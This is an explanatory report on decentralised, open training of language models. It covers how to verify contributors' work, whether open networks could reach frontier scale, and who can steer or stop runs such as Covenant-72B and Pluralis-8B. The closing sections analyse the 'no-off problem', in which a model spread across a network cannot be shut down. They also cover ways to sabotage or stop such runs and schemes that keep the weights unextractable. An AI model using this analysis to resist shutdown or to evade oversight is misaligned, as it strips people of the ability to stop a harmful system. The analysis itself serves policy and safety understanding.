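Even then, hardware sometimes changes a number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. Covenant-72B's selected contributors used roughly 290,000 processor-hours, which implies between three and 29 errors. At a 5 percent audit rate, probably no more than one or two would fall in an audited round, so an organiser might let a contributor repeat a failed job before taking the contributor's stake.

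### Attestation by secure processors

Attestation replaces recomputation with a statement signed by the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A validator sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, which stops the owner from replaying an old statement. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip also isolates the program and its data in a trusted execution environment, so that the owner can't change them after the check.

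In an open run, approved software could fetch the assigned text, train on it and sign the resulting update. A validator could then reject idle, greedy and hostile contributors by checking only the signature.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the validator has to trust the chip maker and the design of the protected area. The validator also has to trust that nobody has extracted a key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a client loses all its guarantees if an attacker obtains the key from even one processor, because the attacker can then sign any statement. This risk is greater in an open run than in a rented data centre, because the potential attacker has the chip at home and can take it apart.

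Few contributors could use trusted hardware today. Nvidia's H100 and its data-centre successors offer a trusted execution environment, with some loss of speed. Nvidia's gaming cards do not, and more than half of Pluralis-8B's machines had a gaming card. Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the security features his monitoring plan needs, and that it might be impossible to add them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

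### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't require trust in a hardware manufacturer. The contributor, as prover, writes the training step as equations between whole numbers and publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes every value in the calculation. It then answers random challenges, which it could answer correctly only by luck if any equation were false. The contributor can generate the challenges itself from a hash of its earlier messages, which makes the proof a single file that anyone can check.

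One common technique is the sumcheck protocol, which can be applied to matrix multiplication because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The protocol checks a claimed sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the prover works through the remaining terms and halves their number, while the verifier does almost no computation.

Xia and colleagues explain that proving takes far longer than training partly because AI chips are built for low-precision numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic with large integers. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time.

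Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved complete training steps for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Their system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove each step on a batch of 16 images. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took 130 milliseconds regardless of how many steps it covered. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, reported proofs in under a second per batch of 64 for a network of similar size, but the networks differ, so the times are not directly comparable.

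For larger models, researchers have proved training steps only in fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues list proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times longer than the step itself, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments.

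At that ratio, a Covenant-72B contributor would need two weeks to prove a 20-minute round on the same hardware. The ratio would probably be higher for pretraining, because every weight changes and the prover could not keep reusing commitments to a fixed model. To reduce the computation, a contributor could prove only a random sample of its steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that do this, zkMLaaS and VeriML. The earlier calculations about stakes and the chance of missing sabotage apply to this sampling too.

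Another way to save computation is to prove something about the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to the weights. An auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves what loss the model reaches on them. This took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the operations the prototype covers. Like Gauntlet, the method measures usefulness and doesn't verify how the training was done. Validators in an open run already have the weights and can measure the loss themselves, but such a proof could show that a validator had computed its scores honestly.

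### A design for proving frontier training

The systems above prove an integer version of the calculation. Real training uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the processors performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this mismatch is unacceptable for checking training and propose a way to prove the floating-point steps.

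1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure.
2. During training, the developer's software hashes selected results from every layer. Devices installed by an auditor hash the traffic between machines, which makes it hard to invent a computation that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats the step from stored weights and supplies those entries with their inputs.
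4. A proof shows that the supplied values match the earlier hashes and that each multiplication, addition and rounding follows the floating-point rules.

Sampling makes the design affordable. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is wrong and the auditor checks $k$ of them, the chance of missing every wrong one is

$$(1-f)^k$$

With $k = 4{,}605$, an error in 1 percent of the entries goes undetected with probability $10^{-20}$. An error in 0.1 percent goes undetected 1 percent of the time, so a careful attacker would change as few entries as possible.

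Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000. They suggest a mix of mostly smaller checks that would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million run. Repeatable arithmetic and hashing would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training.

Most of this is still a design. The overhead of repeatable arithmetic was measured on a model with 7 billion parameters, not 405 billion. The proving times are calculated from an assumed proving speed and an assumed amount of work per multiplication. Nobody has yet proved a backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and say a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. Their estimate of 36 months to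 a working proof of concept depends on reaching that milestone, and the title of their paper overstates what they have shown.

The design would also suit open runs poorly, because the auditor would have to install its recording devices on contributors' premises and the design does not yet cover training across several sites.

### The methods compared

| Method | Extra computation | What the checker relies on | Largest training demonstration |
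|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition | At least 100% | An honest validator and identical arithmetic | 7 billion parameters, on identical processors |
| Random audit of 5% | About 5% | The same, plus a stake of 19 times the saving and a cheat who wants money | As above |
| Dispute between two workers (Verde) | 100%, and 67% or more on both copies for RepOps | One honest worker per job | 1 billion trained, 8 billion fine-tuned (RepOps timings) |
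| Audit on suspicion, with rounding logs | 20–40%, and a full repeat if someone challenges | One honest auditor | 23 million trained, 117 million fine-tuned |
| Attestation | Some loss of speed | The chip maker and the secrecy of every key | None in an open run |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the step, for fine-tuning | Cryptographic assumptions | About 10 million trained, 13 billion fine-tuned with an adapter |
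| Floating-point proof | 2–10% plus the proofs (estimate) | Cryptography, random sampling and the auditor's devices | None |

None of the open pretraining runs reported using an exact check. INTELLECT-2 came closest, since it re-ran work at random and required a stake, but it checked generated text and accepted results within a tolerance.

According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, Verde is used outside pretraining, in Judge. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* presents Judge as a way to evaluate models so that others can check the verdicts. Evaluation is much easier to verify than pretraining because the model's weights do not change.

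## Could an open network train a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and companies train them with more compute than anyone else can assemble. People who expect open networks to produce one usually claim that enough computing power exists outside the largest data centres, that software can combine it over the internet without wasting much, that its owners will contribute it, and that validators can check their work using little compute. The further behind open networks are, the harder these conditions are to meet.

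### The size of the gap

Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B used about

$$6 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. In its analysis of 29 December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest pretraining runs over the internet at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The analysis has no total for Grok 4, but the top of the range implies about 6 × 10²⁶, or 1,250 times Covenant-72B.

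These figures cover any training over the internet, including whitelisted runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Among runs that admitted strangers, Covenant-72B used by far the most operations, about 16 times the 3.1 × 10²² that Avraham and colleagues report for Pluralis-8B.

Epoch AI also puts the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and that of a frontier data centre at 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times faster. The real gap is probably larger, because 9 × 10¹⁷ is the theoretical maximum for 200 B200s, about as many as were active in the run, whereas the data-centre figure assumes that the chips reach only 30 percent of their maximum. Dividing the total operations used to train Covenant-72B by its roughly three months of training gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 5,000 times slower than the data centre.

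### Whether the gap will close

Epoch AI estimates that the compute in internet runs has grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and closing a 1,000-fold gap would take

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half years, probably from unrounded figures, which would mean mid-2031.

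The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI also reports 600,000-fold total growth since 2020, which over five years is 14 times a year rather than 20.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 5,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 14 times | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 times | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| 5 times | Never | Never |

Recent runs suggest a growth rate near the bottom of the table. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came 13 to 16 months later, a five- to sevenfold increase per year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but no published run in 2026 appears to have come near the 5 × 10²⁴ operations that twentyfold growth would imply by October.

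Fast growth was also easier from a tiny starting point. Five more years at 20 times a year would multiply the compute by 3.2 million, to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how large an open one could become:

- Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's generation.
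- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. That would pay for a data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin's machines cannot train models themselves, so this shows only how much investment a token can attract.

Even the Bitcoin figure is about 500 times too small for the five-year projection. An open network growing 20-fold a year would reach that figure in under three years, but frontier models, growing fivefold a year from 6 × 10²⁶, would pass it after one. An open network can therefore catch up only if frontier growth slows sharply. If the frontier stopped at 6 × 10²⁶, the network would get there in about two and a half years.

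### Compute outside the largest data centres

Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. The largest single site has the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Much of the remaining capacity may be idle for long periods, but Epoch AI has no measurement of how much. Most of that remaining capacity is in other companies' data centres.

Gaming and workstation cards are a separate source of computing power. During its steady period, Pluralis-8B's roughly 100 machines did about 9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs nearly 8,000 times that speed, or about 800,000 machines, even if adding machines didn't reduce efficiency. Gamers own far more cards than that, though most of those cards have less than the 24 gigabytes of memory that Pluralis required.

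At about 450 watts each, those 800,000 cards would draw up to 360 megawatts, not counting the computers around them. By Epoch AI's figures, a modern data centre could do the same work in the same time with about 200 megawatts. But the cards already have a power supply, while companies struggle to find a single site with several gigawatts of power. That is one reason Microsoft and Google are connecting separate data centres.

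### What is lost by joining it over the internet

A run wastes more compute as it gains contributors. Epoch AI's estimate, that going from one worker to eight wastes about a third of the compute, extrapolates to

$$\text{useful compute} \propto \frac{N}{1.5^{\log_8 N}} \approx N^{0.8}$$

for $N$ equal contributors, so doubling their number adds about 75 percent. The table shows what it would take to do 1,250 times Covenant-72B's work in the same three months. It uses a price from Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, a 2026 report from Macrocosmos, which puts the rent of eight B200s at about $50 an hour.

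| Contributors | B200s each | Total B200s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, as in Covenant-72B | 10,000 | 169,000 | $2.3 billion |
| 192, Bittensor's default limit for miners | 1,400 | 271,000 | $3.7 billion |
| 2,000 | 215 | 429,000 | $5.9 billion |
| 119,000 | 8 | 950,000 | $13 billion |

The formula extrapolates from results with a handful of workers to thousands, so the bottom rows are very rough. But the trend matters for the idea of an open network, because the cheapest network has a few contributors who each own a data centre. Renting a single data centre for the same work would cost about $0.8 billion if its chips ran at 30 percent of their maximum speed.

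#### Copying the whole model

If a network used Covenant-72B's method to train a trillion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the weights and AdamW's state would take about 6 terabytes at two bytes per number. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so each contributor would need at least four times as many processors.

Speed would also be a problem. Each token takes 14 times as much computation, so a contributor as fast as those who trained Covenant-72B would need 4.6 hours for 30 local steps, and 6,190 rounds would take about three and a half years. If contributors were 14 times faster, training would still take 20 minutes per round, but the updates would be 14 times larger. Exchanging them would take about 16 minutes instead of 70 seconds, or 44 percent of each round.

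Developers can reduce communication delays by compressing more, taking more local steps, or sending one part of the model while training continues on the rest. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's setup train a model eight times larger. Because the right amount of training text grows with the model, that run would use 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with training would allow another fourfold increase, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, one-fortieth of 6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but closing the remaining gap depends on combining methods that nobody has tested together at this size.

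#### Splitting the model

With pipeline stages, no contributor has to hold the whole model. Machines also spend a smaller share of their time sending data when a larger model has wider layers, because doubling the width doubles the activations they exchange but quadruples the computation.

Latency does not improve in the same way. In Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues found that among contributors who met the minimum of 200 megabits per second, those with faster connections processed no more text. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40 percent less than those with the shortest, but they also had weaker cards on average, so the delay explains only part of the difference.

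Memory becomes a limit again when layers are very wide. One layer of Pluralis-8B has roughly 310 million parameters before compression. At a width of 16,384, that of Llama 3.1 405B, a layer has about 3.2 billion. Its weights take 13 gigabytes at 32 bits and its gradients take another 13, so a single layer would fill a 24-gigabyte card. A run could use lower precision or divide the layer among machines, but those machines would have to exchange data much more often.

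Adding machines to each stage also has limits. Pluralis's last stage was the slowest part of the system, yet Avraham and colleagues kept it at 16 machines because they expected extra copies of the stage to drift apart and slow learning by more than the added speed would make up for. A network of 800,000 machines with 126 stages, one for each layer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, would have more than 6,000 copies of every stage. Coordination also became harder after outside contributors joined Pluralis-8B, with lookups in the machines' shared directory taking nine to ten times longer.

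Cruz reports the largest documented test of this design. Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, ran on 48 older A100 processors in five American data centres, split into 16 stages with three copies of each. While training, it reached about 65 percent of the speed Cruz estimates for the same processors in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of its cost. By then it had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. At 9,000 tokens per second, matching that total would take almost four years without pauses. Strangers could not join the test. Macrocosmos had let them join a 15-billion-parameter run in June 2025, but it failed almost immediately from overload and attacks.

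### Will the owners contribute?

Avraham and colleagues say demand to join Pluralis-8B far exceeded its capacity of about 60 contributors. Admitted machines typically waited 5.8 hours for a place. But this demand came from 612 internet addresses, and reaching 800,000 machines would take over a thousand times as many. Covenant-72B, which paid its contributors, had too few contributors for part of its run.

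Pluralis-8B's contributors may not have been typical owners of gaming computers. Half of the machines had more than 504 gigabytes of RAM, while a home computer usually has well under 100, so many were probably rented servers with consumer graphics cards. If so, the run used less idle home hardware than its list of graphics cards suggests.

#### What contributors cost

A Covenant-72B contributor needed eight B200s, which rent for $50 an hour. Cruz puts the price of one of Orion-100B's A100s at $1.25 an hour and a full set of 16 at $20. Joining Orion-100B is therefore cheaper, but the computation is more expensive. At 16-bit precision, eight B200s have a theoretical speed of about 18 quadrillion operations per second and sixteen A100s about 5 quadrillion, so the A100s cost roughly 40 percent more per unit of speed.

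Cruz expects savings from interruptible machines, which cloud companies rent at discounts of up to 90 percent because they can reclaim the machines at short notice. Training over the internet copes with losing machines better than ordinary training does. But the discounts depend on spare capacity, and a network that needed hundreds of thousands of processors would probably push the price up.

#### Who pays

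Bittensor pays contributors mostly with newly created tokens, and the money comes from whoever buys them. *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, an article on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, reports that daily issuance halved from 7,200 TAO to 3,600 in December 2025. When Covenant AI's founder sold about 37,000 TAO in April 2026, BlockEden.xyz valued them at $10.2 million, or $276 each. At that price, a year's new tokens are worth about $360 million, shared among miners, validators and owners on 128 subnets.

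MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* reports that Barry Silbert, founder of the cryptocurrency investment company Digital Currency Group, puts the amount available to participants at more than $100 million a year. Investors in a token gain from optimism about it, but his figure is consistent with the sum above. That is enough to pay for runs like Covenant-72B, which would cost about $2.7 million at Cruz's rental price, counting every active contributor. The cheapest frontier run in the table above would cost more than six years' worth of new tokens across all subnets.

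The subsidy is also unstable. BTC-ECHO reports that only subnets with a net inflow of investors' money receive new tokens, so a training run could lose its funding halfway because investors moved elsewhere. TAO fell by at least 20 percent within hours of Covenant AI's departure. After each halving, TAO's price must double to keep the budget the same. In the MPost interview, Mark Basa, who runs a site that tracks subnets, acknowledges that some have received millions in new tokens and "built very little".

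Income from the finished model could replace the subsidy. Avraham and colleagues want no contributor to hold the complete weights, so that users would have to pay the network to run the model. They have not reported any income from this. A model that anyone can download, like Covenant-72B, gives its contributors little to sell.

### Checking a much larger network

Scoring updates by their effect on the loss takes a similar share of compute at any scale, but the work has to be spread over many validators. In Templar-1B, one validator scored five contributors per round, or about 31,000 evaluations over 6,190 rounds. That is too few to score each of 119,000 contributors once. More validators would solve this if they were honest and did their own evaluations. For a trillion-parameter model, each validator would also need enough hardware to run it.

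Exact checks scale less well, because none of the methods for making different processors produce identical results has worked at close to this size. A larger network also has more people who might try to poison the model, and the extra honest work would probably do little to protect it.

### Reinforcement learning and generated text

Pretraining's share of model development is shrinking as reinforcement learning takes up more of the work. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which outsiders can do separately. Validators can check this work quickly, as in INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI adds that workers can use a model a few versions old, so they can keep generating answers while the next version downloads.

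This makes reinforcement learning the most promising job for an open network, although a large model is still slow to distribute. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte, which the median Pluralis-8B contributor would need more than three hours to download. If workers could be at most five versions behind, the trainer could release a new version only about every 40 minutes. Sending only the changes between versions would shorten the download.

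Someone also has to supply the pretrained model. Prime Intellect started INTELLECT-2 from a model that another developer had released, and a network that did the same would be improving a company's model. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor, in a centralised setting.

### The best case on each side

Enthusiasts can value an open network even if it never overtakes the largest companies. Chips and training methods keep improving, so the same money buys a better model each year, and Epoch AI expects models trained over the internet not to trail far behind. If power shortages, costs or regulation slowed progress at the frontier, a network with Bitcoin's level of investment would have enough compute to reach it. BTC-ECHO reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets people outside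 the large companies take part. On this view, it is worth wasting some compute so that many groups can build a model, even a slightly worse one.

Sceptics can accept all of the engineering results and still doubt that an open network could train a frontier model. Cruz recalls a leading researcher who compared pretraining over the internet to "fighting gravity", and the overheads described above explain why. The network is most efficient when its contributors are few and large, but anyone who owns 10,000 B200s can train a model alone or rent them to someone who will. Better compression does not remove this problem, because large companies can use it too. Epoch AI expects those companies to avoid training over the internet, since they can afford efficient data centres, but Google DeepMind and Meta already publish much of the research on low-communication training.

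The sceptics have the better argument about whether open networks can match the frontier in pretraining, since every estimate here leaves those networks far short. Their argument is weaker against open networks that train useful smaller models or generate text for reinforcement learning.

### The planned trillion-parameter run

After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. "We are going to train 1 Trillion", he wrote on Discord, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, reported that the subnet had committed to a trillion-parameter training run in mid-to-late May. American regulators were due to decide in August whether the investment company Grayscale could offer ordinary investors a fund holding TAO, Bittensor's token. BlockEden.xyz thought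 a successful run could help persuade them to approve it, but warned that most of the methods had been tested only on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Teutonic began far smaller. Its first contest, on 13 April, started from a model with 0.9 billion parameters. Later that month, TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reported that a one-billion-parameter training run had finished and a 3.3-billion-parameter run had begun. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* then described plans for a 24-billion-parameter model that passes data through the same layers several times. The model that Dendrite Holdings released in August has 8.6 billion parameters.

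The next model in the series has about 110 billion parameters. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a description posted by the Hugging Face user greyAll, presents it as a starting file with random weights and no pretraining. The trillion-parameter run had apparently not begun by then, three months after its planned date.

Others made large claims in the same months. 0G Labs (2026) announced in March that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections, which it said beat Covenant-72B. It also promised to retrain the model in public and release the weights, which suggests that outsiders could not easily check the original. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that the subnet Chutes demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines connected over the internet. Neither claim establishes that strangers can pool their hardware to train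 a model that large.

Teutonic's contests would not establish it either, because, as on Subnet 9, every serious challenger needs hardware that can train the whole model.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to training compute. The 110-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many interchangeable blocks, so it uses about 7.3 billion parameters per token. A trillion-parameter model that used the same share of its parameters would use about 66 billion per token, slightly fewer than Covenant-72B. Trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, it would need only about a thousandth of the compute implied for Grok 4.

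## Who can steer or stop an open training run

Networks far smaller than a frontier data centre can still produce models that people use, so it matters who can steer or stop a run. A run that anyone can join may still depend on one company's server, because the right to join is only one of the five powers that an organiser can hand over. A run is outside anyone's control only if it would continue after any single person, company or government pulled out or tried to shut it down.

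### Who held what

The two largest runs that admitted strangers placed their controls in different hands.

| Point of control | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code and recipe | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Training data | Covenant AI, which prepared and hosted public web text | Pluralis, which prepared public web text and apparently ran the programs that fed it in |
| Judging contributors | The leading validator, probably run by Covenant AI | Pluralis, which could remove machines but did not score updates |
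| Storage | Cloudflare, through the contributors' own accounts | A commercial cloud, through Pluralis's account |
| Admission | Bittensor's blockchain, for a fee | Pluralis, whose service signed every credential |
| Payment | Newly issued Bittensor tokens | None reported |
| Finished weights | Anyone who downloads them | Pluralis |

Covenant AI controlled the recipe and changed it during the run. After about 110,000 local steps, the loss and several other measures stopped improving, and the organisers cut the step size for combined updates from 1 to 0.65. Lidin and colleagues do not mention consulting contributors. A contributor who disagreed could leave, or ignore the recipe and risk a lower score.

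Pluralis could change its rules just as freely. Avraham and colleagues explain that its admission service stored the hardware requirements, the joining rate and the limit on contributors as settings that staff could alter during the run.

Losing their organisers would have affected the two runs very differently. Every Covenant-72B contributor had a complete copy of the model at the start of each round, and the main training text was public. If the leading validator had gone offline, the remaining contributors could have agreed on another one and continued from the last round. However, they would have needed a reason to continue, since the tokens paid for their hardware.

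Only Pluralis's own machines held the first and last stages in the Pluralis-8B run, so the company could have ended the run by switching off those 24 machines. It could also have expelled every outsider by refusing to renew their credentials. Pluralis had at least four machines in every stage, so it could have finished the run alone, though more slowly.

### The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor

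Covenant AI wrote the training recipe for Covenant-72B, but Bittensor's blockchain admitted and paid the contributors, so control of the blockchain mattered to the run. In April 2026, a month after Lidin and colleagues published their results, Covenant AI left Bittensor. It alleged that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, kept effective control of a system presented as decentralised. Steeves denied this.

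The two sides had been close collaborators. Steeves co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet with five of the researchers who later produced Covenant-72B.

For several years, Bittensor's documentation described a formal process for changing the blockchain. A Triumvirate of three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, proposed changes, and a Senate of validators with large stakes approved them. Under those rules no individual could change the network alone, but nobody outside the foundation could propose a change. This supports part of Covenant AI's complaint, that power was concentrated, but does not establish that one man held it.

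Informal control is harder to document. A founder with no special vote may still decide matters because developers and large token holders follow his lead. After Covenant AI left, Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 under a new name and announced a much larger training run. That shows he had influence and resources, but somebody had to take over the abandoned subnet, and his doing so does not prove he could have forced Covenant AI out.

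Both sides had money at stake. Covenant AI's founder sold about $10 million of tokens around the time of the departure, and Bittensor's supporters still held tokens that would lose value if the network looked centrally run.

The dispute came too late to affect the finished model. Covenant AI had already released the weights, including intermediate checkpoints, under the Apache License, which lets anyone use and modify them. The two sides could still contest only the subnet and its future funding.

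### Long's argument for networks without an owner

Before either run took place, Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, argued for training models without a controlling company and described the main danger of doing so. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he proposed that contributors jointly own the models they train.

He argues that larger models will keep getting better and more expensive, so only a few companies and states will be able to train them. He concludes that free releases will eventually stop, because nobody can keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Covenant-72B is a small counterexample, because token buyers paid for it and its developers gave it away, but the same subsidy would not cover a frontier run.

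Long argues that payment can attract more computing power than any company owns. He compares the 350,000 H100 processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, with Bitcoin's average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. Volunteer projects have attracted far less. By his figures, Folding@home peaked at about 1.2 exaflops (a measure of calculations per second), while Meta's processors could reach 350.

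Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is about 70 times Meta's 0.24, somewhat less than the "two orders of magnitude" that Long claims. The larger problem is that he compares electricity rather than useful computation, and Bitcoin machines cannot train models. Long is still right that an open network can in principle draw on both large data centres and scattered machines, whereas a closed one excludes the owners of scattered machines.

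Long then argues that the engineering is feasible. A suitable system would need to do five things at once:

- communicate over ordinary internet connections,
- train models too large for any one machine,
- let machines come and go,
- use machines of different speeds,
- withstand malicious participants without relying on a central server.

No system met all five conditions in 2024. Pluralis-8B has since met the first four at a modest scale, but not the fifth, because Pluralis's own machines did all the averaging and nobody tested the run against malicious contributors.

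The next step is shared ownership, in which contributors would receive credentials in proportion to their training work and users would need credentials to run the model. Contributors could sell theirs, so a useful model would repay the people who trained it. This works only if nobody can take the weights and run them more cheaply elsewhere. It also requires a way to check training work, and Long acknowledges that no effective proof of that work existed for large models. He suggests deposits and occasional recomputation instead. Neither Pluralis-8B nor Covenant-72B used this scheme.

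### The no-off problem

If all of this worked, nobody acting alone could turn the model off. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. A company can cut power to its servers on the orders of a few people, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts.

Long worries about a model that influences people against their interests, either because its alignment failed or because someone trained it to. Such a model would not need to be conscious or have goals of its own. If it were profitable, owners who left would lose income, and newcomers would have a reason to replace them. Long concludes that stopping it would require all participants to withdraw within a short time.

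A training run can be easier to stop than that conclusion suggests if the model is split into stages, because the run stops when every copy of any one stage disappears, even if the other stages are intact. In Pluralis-8B, a typical middle stage had about 16 machines out of roughly 100. Someone who could take those 16 offline at once, and delete any saved copies of their layers, would leave the network with a model missing four layers. Retraining those layers would take much less computation than training the whole model, but the model would be useless in the meantime. To guard against such an attack, the network's operators could keep more copies of each stage and hide where each stage was.

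Stopping a network is also easier while the model is still training. Long suggests that outsiders could ruin a dangerous run by joining repeatedly and sending bad gradients. Under the 5 percent audits described earlier, with a stake of $133 for each job, someone who sent 100 bad updates would expect to lose about five stakes, or $665. A government or a vandal could easily afford this. The method might fail against a run that limits the size of each update, and it has no effect on a model that has finished training.

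Better checking weakens this remedy. If validators could easily detect every false update, nobody could derail the run from inside, and Long writes that physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. The methods that would make an open run trustworthy would therefore also make it harder to stop, at least for people who don't control its code, data or admission.

### Keeping the weights inside the network

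Long's proposal works only if no participant can leave with a full copy of the weights. Splitting the model into stages does not prevent this, because someone could copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under a new name to copy another. If a model had 100 stages and an attacker's five machines each received a random stage every time they joined, the attacker would need about 100 rounds to collect them all.

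*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeatedly changing the weights in a way that leaves the model's behaviour intact, so that stages copied at different times don't work together. Suppose two neighbouring stages multiply their input by 6 and then by 5, for a total of 30. The network can double the first number and halve the second, giving 12 and 2.5, and the total stays the same. If it later triples the first and divides the second by three, they become 36 and about 0.83. Someone who copied the first stage at the start and the second at the end has 6 and about 0.83, which multiply to 5 instead of 30.

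With single numbers, an attacker could guess the missing factor. The real method uses large matrices. If $V_i$ is the last weight matrix of one stage and $U_{i+1}$ the first of the next, the two machines agree on a random invertible matrix $T$ and apply

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i T, \qquad U_{i+1} \leftarrow T^{-1} U_{i+1}$$

The product $V_i T T^{-1} U_{i+1}$ equals $V_i U_{i+1}$, so the pair works as before. Both machines then delete $T$. To join copies taken at different times, an attacker would need the product of all the transforms applied in between. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each transform has about 4.2 million entries.

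An attacker who was present for one change knows that transform, so the network makes newcomers wait for two changes before assigning them a stage. The attacker must then collect every stage within about three consecutive changes. Long and colleagues approximate the chance of this as

$$(T-2)\,(3pR)^S$$

where $T$ is now the number of changes over the life of the network, $p$ is the share of machines the attacker controls, $R$ is the number of copies of each stage, and $S$ is the number of stages. The approximation makes sense only when $3pR$ is well below 1. In the example above, five machines could collect at most 15 of the 100 stages in three changes, so the attack would fail.

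The protection is much weaker for a model with few stages. Ten machines placed at random in a seven-stage model would cover every stage at once about one time in ten, and transforms do not help against someone who holds matching pieces. Long and colleagues suggest restricting each participant to a single stage, but to enforce that, the network would have to recognise when several accounts belong to one person, which is the Sybil problem again.

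#### What the tests found

Long and colleagues simulated the method on single machines. Applying 10,000 transforms to two small models barely changed their predictions at 32-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, accumulated errors made the models unusable unless the software also kept a more precise copy on disk. Applying a transform every 30 seconds made a model run about 3 percent slower and use about 10 percent more graphics memory. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, the best transforms gave a final loss within 0.01 of ordinary training.

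They then tried to repair a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model made of mismatched pieces. Its perplexity began above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch.

That is a substantial barrier, but it falls short of Long's own 2024 definition, which requires that taking the model use more compute than training it. An attacker with all the pieces could still save up to 40 percent of the training compute. The test also put a mismatch between every pair of adjacent layers. In Pluralis-8B, the four or six consecutive layers in each stage would have stayed intact, so repairing the six boundaries might take much less work, though nobody has tested this.

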